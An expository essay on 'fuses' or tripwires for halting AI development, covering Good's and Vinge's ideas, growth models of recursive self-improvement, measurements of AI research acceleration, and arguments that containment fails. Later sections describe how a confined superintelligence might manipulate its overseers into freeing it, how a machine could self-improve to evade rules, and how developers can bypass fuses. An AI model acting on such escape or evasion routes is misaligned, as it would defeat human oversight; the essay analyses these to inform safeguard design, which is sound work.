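# Fuses for AI development and whether the Singularity can be steered or bounded

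## What the Singularity is and what a fuse for AI would be

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can predict or control. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and years of progress happen in months or less. Much of the debate is about whether and when the Singularity will come. A separate question is what people could set up beforehand to stop it, slow it or steer it in a better direction. One such safeguard, informally called a fuse, stops or slows AI development when a measured quantity passes a limit.

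### Good's argument and its condition

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so if people build an ultraintelligent machine, it will be better at designing machines than they are. It can then design a machine better than itself, and its successor can do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

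The argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Even a better designer might find each improvement harder than the one before, in which case the gains would shrink and the explosion would die out. Good had already considered something like this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In that essay, engineers start with a machine about as bright, in potential, as a small lizard. For many times the money they could probably match a human baby, and for slightly more again "the baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it has none, and offered no derivation for this guess. The predicted dates were also guesses, 1978 in the earlier essay and "more probable than not" within the twentieth century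 in the later one. Both dates passed without such a machine, which is evidence against Good's sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, but much weaker evidence against the inference about what would follow.

Later writers often drop the condition about docility. James Barrat complained on Gizmodo about this omission and about the neglect of Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ends its quotation from Good just before the word "provided". The cut removes the problem in the passage, which is that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and only if it was willing to tell them. Good also had doubts about the machine's value. He put it at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, but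 remarked that the sign of the figure was uncertain.

A fuse is one way to avoid relying on the machine to be docile. People choose the rule while they still understand the machine, and the rule does not depend on the machine's advice.

Good's loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then build better ones. It is a matter of degree, and some of it is already happening. Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reports an estimate made for the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one year Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks as they would previously have gained in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio, a sceptic, objects that such benchmarks favour problems whose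 answers a computer can check, and that choosing research questions and abandoning failed approaches are different skills. Anyone designing a fuse has to deal with this dispute, because a fuse needs a measure of AI progress to monitor.

### Vinge's Singularity

The current sense of "Singularity" comes mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, it will create even more intelligent entities in even less time, and people will reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching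 "singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress rather than the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

Good described a mechanism, while Vinge described a limit on foresight. An intelligence explosion might hit a ceiling early and leave a world that people still understand. Vinge also counted intelligent computers as only one of four routes to the Singularity, along with large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. This complicates the design of a fuse, because engineers can measure parts of a mechanism, such as computing power or the rate of improvement, but nobody has a way to detect the moment when human models of the world stop working.

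People have also come to use "Singularity" more loosely. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* says that Singularity University, which teaches courses on "exponential technology", uses the word to mean roughly the disruption that follows when a new technology such as digital photography overtakes an old one. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. The claim has some basis, because progress in 2026 is extraordinarily fast, but governments and companies are still making plans and rules for AI and expecting them to matter, which they could hardly do after Vinge's Singularity.

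### The transhumanists and the terms of the change

Transhumanists were among the first to take the idea seriously. They believe that humanity is at an early phase of its development, and that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind. Bostrom traces the movement through the futurist FM-2030, who taught in New York in the 1960s, to Max More and Tom Morrow, who started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's mailing list brought together enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and machine intelligence. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, partly to give the movement academic respectability.

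Many of them understandably welcomed an explosion. If machines tackled the hardest problems of science, medicine would advance by "giant strides every month", as Good had put it, and people then alive might live to benefit. Vinge thought that in the best case immortality would be achievable. But Bostrom found transhumanists split between those who thought the Singularity likely and those who thought AI would probably never bring any very abrupt change.

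They also had reasons to want the change guided. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's collective statement of its views, warns that a badly designed superintelligence (a machine mind far beyond the best human ones) could cause human extinction, and that the first superintelligence might serve only "a single person or a small group". It describes putting the total chance of existential disaster, from all causes, below 20% as "unduly optimistic".

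The second danger divided the movement politically. More's early extropianism included a principle of "spontaneous order", which he later replaced with "open society". *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* says that libertarian transhumanists of this kind had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals". James Hughes answered them with what he called democratic transhumanism. Bostrom writes that it calls for governments to regulate the new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, and for individuals to keep control over their own bodies.

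Elections, courts and treaties take years to settle demands like these, because they have to decide who gets a treatment, who pays, what stays forbidden and what happens to people who decline. An intelligence explosion that took only months would be over before the bargaining had properly begun. So even someone who wants the posthuman future has a reason to want a way to hold the process at one stage while people argue about the next.

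### The four parts of a fuse

A household fuse is a thin wire in a circuit that melts when the current is too high, cutting the power until somebody replaces the fuse. A fuse for AI needs four similar parts: something to measure, a limit, an action triggered when the measurement passes the limit, and somebody with the authority to reset it.

Suppose a law requires a company to halt any training run that exceeds a fixed number of arithmetic operations until a regulator clears it. The measurement is the computation used, the limit is the fixed number, the action is the halt, and the regulator controls the reset. A company that promises to pause if its models become dangerous has specified an action but no measurement or limit, and it controls the reset itself. An outsider could therefore never show that it had broken the promise.

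A household fuse has two advantages over a fuse for AI. First, it measures the danger directly, because the current is what starts the fire, whereas computing power and test scores are only proxies for what people fear about AI. Second, the same wire senses the current and breaks the circuit. In AI, detection and response are usually separate, so people have to act on a test result after they get it. The detecting part alone is a tripwire, a test or measurement whose result is meant to trigger a fixed response.

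"Fuse" is an informal term, and writers use several others for much the same thing. "Circuit breaker" suggests a device that somebody can switch back on. A safety valve lets off pressure while the boiler keeps running, which is closer to slowing a process than to stopping it.

The idea is older than this vocabulary. Yorick Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though Turing added that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He was describing a switch operated by a person, and he specified no measurement or limit. In 1962 Good proposed that there should eventually be a single machine under the control of the United Nations, but his proposal specifies little beyond who would be in charge. According to Vinge, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler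 wanted to surround superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The word "fuse" appears in a 2010 proposal for a shutdown mechanism inside the machine.

### A ceiling, a speed limit or a direction

People who agree that AI needs a fuse may want different things from it. Some want bounding, which means setting a limit on how capable any system may become. Others want pacing, which means slowing the growth of the most capable models without necessarily halting it. Steering means influencing which abilities arrive first, who holds them, and what people can still undo, without specifying a limit or a speed.

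Which aim a fuse serves depends largely on whether and how it is reset. A limit on computing power is a ceiling if nobody may raise it, but it works as a speed limit if an agency raises it a little every year.

A current plan for pacing comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, with 2040 as the target, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, as Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a decade cautiously making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the changes reversible. The last two aims are steering, so the plan, like most serious plans, combines pacing with steering. The scenario also suggests that pacing might bring little calm. Even with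 the slowdown, only 8% of Americans still have a paid job by the mid-2030s, and economic growth roughly doubles each year.

Transhumanists have already debated how to steer technology. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for a stop to research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Humanity+ reports the replies that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and that attempting one would delay protective technologies and weaken whoever complied. Humanity+ instead favours "differential technological development", which means holding back harmful technologies while speeding up beneficial ones. A fuse can limit one line of research and leave another free, but it cannot speed up the free one.

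Steering also requires knowing which line of development is safer. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he thought people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can set off an avalanche. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay, partly because a reviewer pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

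### How a fuse can fail

A fuse can blow too late or unnecessarily, it can be bypassed, or its owner can remove it.

The faster progress is, the further a system can overshoot the limit before a halt takes effect. Suppose the measured quantity doubles every *T* months, the developer tests every three months, and a halt takes another three months to arrange. If a system crosses the limit just after a test, it keeps growing for six months and reaches up to 2^(6/*T*) times the limit. That is twice the limit if the quantity doubles every six months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. An intelligence explosion is a fall in *T*, so a fuse that works well in ordinary times may be useless in the situation it was built for.

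The obvious remedy is to set the limit much lower, but that would cause needless stops, which delay medicines and other benefits. Humanity+ notes the argument that the poorest people may tolerate more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. Repeated false alarms also make everyone affected by the fuse less willing to tolerate it.

Bypass means that development continues where nobody is measuring it. The work may move to another country, or to a method that needs less of whatever the fuse measures. Good unintentionally described a subtler version when he responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover such a machine, because no new model would be created.

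Removing a fuse takes no such ingenuity. People tired of blown fuses have sometimes bridged the gap with a coin, and a company or government that expects profit or military advantage from the next AI model has a much stronger motive to bypass a fuse. If it controls the reset, it may be able to do so without breaking a rule, by raising the limit, choosing an easier test, or declaring that circumstances have changed. Giving control of the reset to someone who does not benefit from continued development rules out this method, provided that the company or government cannot take that control back.

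## The self-improvement loop and how much time it leaves

Good did not say how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Researchers have since tried to estimate its speed, mostly with models borrowed from growth economics. The estimates matter for a fuse because they roughly indicate how long people would have between noticing an explosion and losing the ability to respond.

### How better AI becomes more researchers

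AI developers make progress through better hardware or better software. Software here means everything except the chips, namely training methods, data, the design of the model and the tools around it. New hardware takes years because it requires new factories and data centres, but a better model can start work on its successor almost at once. Most of the recent research therefore concerns what Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't require more chips.

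In the self-improvement loop, a better AI system enlarges a company's research workforce, since the company can run many copies of it and each may work faster or better than a person. That workforce then finds ways to make the next system more capable or to run it with less computing power, so the same chips can support an even larger workforce.

AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run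 than today's. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper's agreement with their earlier one is not independent support.

Twenty million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work, compete for the same chips and run out of easy ideas. Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up or slows down depends on how these losses compare with the growth of the workforce.

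### The growth model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling *S* doubles the amount of research the same chips can do, and let *g* be the rate at which *S* grows. Once AI does all the research, the usual model is

*g* = *c*·*S*^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to added labour. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower they get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Better software therefore raises *g* by supplying more researchers and lowers it by using up the easy ideas. The ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort, shows which effect wins. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and fades below 1.

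How fast it speeds up takes a few lines to derive. When *S* rises by 1%, *g* rises by about (λ−β)%, and *S* itself rises at the rate *g*, so

d*g*/d*t* = (λ−β)·*g*²

Solving this from a starting rate *g*₀ gives 1/*g* = 1/*g*₀ − (λ−β)·*t*. Setting *g* to ten times *g*₀ then gives the time for the pace of progress to rise tenfold:

*t* = 0.9/((λ−β)·*g*₀)

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the computation to reach the same ability a year later. Using this as the starting rate gives a *g*₀ of about 1.8, the natural logarithm of 6. With λ = 1 and *r* = 1.5, β is two thirds, and the tenfold rise takes 0.9/(0.33 × 1.8), or about 1.5 years. By then software is a thousand times better than at the start, and progress that used to take a year takes five weeks.

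The pace rises slowly for most of that time, taking ten months to double and another eight to reach ten times its starting level. Two months later the model's growth rate becomes infinite, so the model stopped describing anything real some time before that.

If *r* = 0.8 and λ is still 1, β is 1.25 and the growth rate halves in 1/(0.25 × 1.8), or about 2.2 years. Software still becomes sixteen times better in that time. Progress is fast by ordinary standards even as the loop fades, because it starts from today's pace.

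Both results depend on *g*₀. If research is already running at twice the old pace when AI takes over the last of the work, the tenfold rise takes nine months instead of eighteen.

### Diminishing returns

So the value of *r* matters a great deal, and the evidence for it is thin. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of software performance with the growth of research effort in three subfields of AI and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, which is again about sixfold a year. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace has risen tenfold after about 17 months, when a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The formula above gives 15 months for the same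 inputs. Theirs is longer because they hold the pace constant within each doubling and round the number of doublings up.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. But the result does not depend much on this. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold rise takes about 21 months.

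The uncertainty in *r* is a bigger problem. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The estimates may also be biased. The data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some software ideas help only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs and little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would then be lower than estimated. But the estimates could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way.

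An *r* above 1 is therefore a reasonable bet, but nobody has established it. Even if *r* is above 1, it cannot stay there, because software eventually runs into physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### Computing power for experiments

The model also leaves out experiments, which researchers need to test their ideas and which use chips. If twenty million AI researchers share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments today, most of them will be waiting to run their tests.

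How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace testing, perhaps through better choice of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1 they eventually add nothing without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a σ below 1 comes close to ruling out a software explosion. It would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

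They estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, by checking how the mix of staff and computing power changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, well within the range that allows an explosion. When they counted the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model instead, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. The results differ because frontier models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

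The pessimistic result depends on a poorly supported assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training computing throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did. The optimistic result is also questionable, because adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

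The main question is whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for frontier training and for experiments in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help, and developers already do some of it. Companies have the records that could answer this question, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require them to report some of those figures.

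### Tasks that only people can do

If AI can speed up nine tenths of research without limit but the last tenth stays at human speed, research as a whole becomes at most ten times faster. That last tenth would end the explosion at about the point where the calculation above stopped.

The remainder need not stay the same size, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of them only by people. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers but doesn't reduce the share of tasks that need people, whereas greater capability does. In such a model, extra copies eventually add very little, and research keeps accelerating only if capability rises fast enough to keep removing human tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about the value of computing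 power. As long as people remain necessary for part of the work, the more computing power a company devotes to AI researchers relative to human ones, the less each additional unit is worth.

Chan and colleagues cite some theoretical work which finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome these bottlenecks. But nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Choosing research questions and abandoning failing projects, the skills Salvaggio emphasised, are plausible candidates.

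### Training runs and the length of a generation

A frontier training run can take three months or more. The growth model leaves out this delay and has *S* rise smoothly, as if every small improvement took effect immediately.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models self-improvement as a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. Each trip around the loop improves the AI by some amount and takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. He illustrates this with a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, infinitely many doublings have happened.

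Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero. If every generation takes some minimum time, even a day, only a finite number fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each one adds. Ord proves that the capability curve becomes vertical only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If generation *n* takes 1/*n* of a year, the curve never becomes vertical, even when every generation multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. It can become vertical with shrinking gains if generation *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year. Because a minimum generation time seems very likely in practice, Ord concludes that the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical.

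Mathematicians call such a vertical curve a singularity, but Vinge meant something else. People could lose the ability to predict or control events long before any curve became vertical, so Ord's proof does little to rule out the Singularity. He thinks a likely course would begin with the present exponential growth, speed up as AI shortens the generations, continue as a much faster exponential once the generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't think even this is the most likely future. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, although one is credible.

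Long training runs may make a fuse harder to design. If progress is ten times faster and training still takes three months, each new model represents two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Anyone who tests only finished models gets no warning from the capability levels in between. Developers can also avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and nobody knows how far that can go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, adds that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking whether a change is an improvement may take more resources. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would be easy to collect and could be used in a fuse.

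### Experiments in the physical world

A clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, however clever its designer is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated a researcher who chooses which hypotheses to test. Greater intelligence improved the choices, which meant fewer wasted tests even when tests were slow, but it did not shorten the tests. With slow physical tests, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to find everything there was to find, compared with 9.4 with fast digital tests. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one.

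This brake would slow AI's effects on the world much more than the loop itself. AI research is largely digital, with quick tests and clear measures of success, and Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker there. A software explosion might therefore produce an extremely capable AI researcher well before it produced new medicines or machines. A shortage of training data could also hold back work on medicines and machines. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's progress. Developers have had the most success replacing it in mathematics and programming, where, unlike in biology, a computer can check the answers.

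### How far automation has gone

The model describes research that AI does entirely by itself, and companies have not reached that point. Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had taken over 26% of the old work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work people still lead.

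Other measurements give different estimates of the effect's size. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding tools alone more than double a researcher's output, if the code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times and in their speed at 3 times. People are bad at estimating such gains, and that month METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for basing part of its risk assessment on a small staff survey.

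The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the doubled pace that Salvaggio reported. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

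Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmarks also have the bias towards checkable tasks that Salvaggio criticised. Even so, some acceleration now looks more likely than none, and AI is probably responsible for much of it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's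 leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether Anthropic had reached the twofold threshold was largely a matter of judgement.

Better measurements may not arrive in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Ord points out that one popular measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, can shoot towards infinity simply because a system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, without being able to do anything harder.

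### Naam's objection and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress. But he calculates from current data that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that high figures for AI-written code mean much smaller gains in research, that real research is harder than the benchmarks, and that each further step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep up the present pace. Naam, a futurist with a good record on solar power and batteries, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

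This need not contradict an *r* above 1, because the two claims are about different stages. Naam's figure rests on data from companies where people still lead most of the research, while *r* describes the loop after AI has taken over all of it. Each additional task that AI takes over strengthens the loop. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much stronger the loop becomes as AI replaces people, and current data provide little evidence about that.

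Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's November assessment weakens that part of his case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, because a company that gives its staff a powerful new tool may double its pace once and then stay there. METR's result is compatible with both a one-time gain and the early part of an explosion, since the first doubling is slow in the growth model too. Nobody has yet tested whether the pace keeps rising while the number of staff and chips stays the same.

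In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants one of the sceptics' main points, that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, remains agnostic about the explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the safety debate should centre on it and expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one. The case of *r* = 0.8 supports him up to a point, since a sixteenfold improvement in little more than two years would transform a great deal, but whether an explosion happens makes a large difference to the design of a fuse.

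### What the speed leaves for a safeguard

Suppose development stops three months after the measured quantity passes the fuse's limit. If *r* is below 1, progress during the delay never exceeds three months' worth at the starting pace, because the pace only falls. If *r* is 1.5, the progress made during the delay depends on how early the fuse trips. The table uses the growth model with λ = 1 and sixfold gains a year, with the pace still rising during the delay.

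| Pace when the fuse trips | Time left until the pace is tenfold | Progress during the three-month response, in time at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 18 months | 3 months |
| Twice the starting pace | 8 months | 7 months |
| Five times | 2 months | 2.3 years |
| Ten times | None | No finite figure |

The last entry is infinite only because the model has no minimum generation time. At a steady tenfold pace, the figure would be two and a half years, which is enough to defeat a safeguard designed for the previous AI system.

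A slow fuse therefore has to trip early, around the first doubling of the pace, when the evidence is still ambiguous. METR took eleven weeks to produce an estimate whose plausible range ran from barely any acceleration to almost threefold. If an investigation of that length began when the pace was five times its starting level, the pace would pass ten times that level before the investigation ended. Avoiding that delay would require taking the measurements continuously and agreeing on the response beforehand.

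The alternative is to slow the loop so that people have time to measure it, for example with caps on computing power or waiting periods between models. Luuk's simulation offers some support for this. In the digital setting, a superintelligent researcher finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the hundred steps required slow outside authorisation. The delays slowed the faster researcher proportionally more because it had been wasting so little time before.

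## The arguments that no safeguard can hold

Several writers have tried to show that no safeguard can hold. If none can, even a fuse that trips early is worthless. Some argue that nobody could contain or check a finished superintelligence, and others that nobody can stop or slow the work that leads to one. A fuse acts during that work, so a proof that people could never control a finished superintelligence would not show that fuses fail, and it would be a good reason to install one.

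### Competition and bans

Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and that a ban takes this advantage away only from those who obey it. He concluded that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first", even if every government were in deadly fear of the result.

This argument applies directly to fuses because it concerns the development of superintelligence. If it is right, a fuse that binds only some developers just changes who develops superintelligence first. The argument is much weaker against a fuse that binds everyone. The only reason Vinge gave for why such a fuse would be impossible is the strength of the temptation. Whether rivals such as the United States and China could detect and deter cheating is a separate question.

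The argument also conflicts with Vinge's own claim that a superintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever builds one first gains nothing, and a government that agreed with him would want to lead at every step of development except the last. But nobody knows which step is the last, and every earlier step will have benefited whoever led it.

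A ban that some developers ignore can still delay the Singularity, since the developers who obey it may be the ones who were ahead. Vinge asked whether people could prevent it, so he had no reason to count a delay as a success. Someone who wants to slow AI development would, though the delay might also let the least scrupulous developer take the lead.

### Confining a faster mind

Vinge thought that locking up a finished machine would fail too. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than fifty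 thousand years to plan.

The best reply is that speed gives the prisoner more time to think but no new information or ability to act. It can escape only by getting its masters to do something, and they decide how much of its advice to read. If they read one page a day, it has 2,700 years to write each page but learns how they reacted only once a day. They could also erase its memory after every answer. One very carefully written page might still work, especially if the prisoner is cleverer as well as faster. Vinge considered a cleverer mind the more serious case, and doubted that even a thousand years of thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight.

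Stricter confinement makes escape harder but the machine less useful. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a completely sealed machine, which knows nothing about the real world, cannot help with any real problem. Vinge similarly argued that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour. His argument about competition applies even if confinement works technically.

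### The perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, set out to prove that containment is impossible even if programmers can state precisely what they want to prevent. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, a program that takes any other program and its input and always determines in finite time whether running it would harm people.

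The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and afterwards does something harmful.
2. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and harms nobody.
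3. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops, and if the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
4. This works for every *T* and *I*, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Therefore no perfect harm-checker exists.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world.

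Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle described the conjecture as still open in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that doesn't rule out a larger one.

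Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived, which would be worse news for a tripwire. They relied on Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Fox replied that the theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs alone. Intelligence probably depends on speed too, since ChatGPT would seem less intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. On this view, it is an open question whether a perfect detector of intelligence can exist. In any case, a tripwire only has to work on the models that companies build, not on every possible program.

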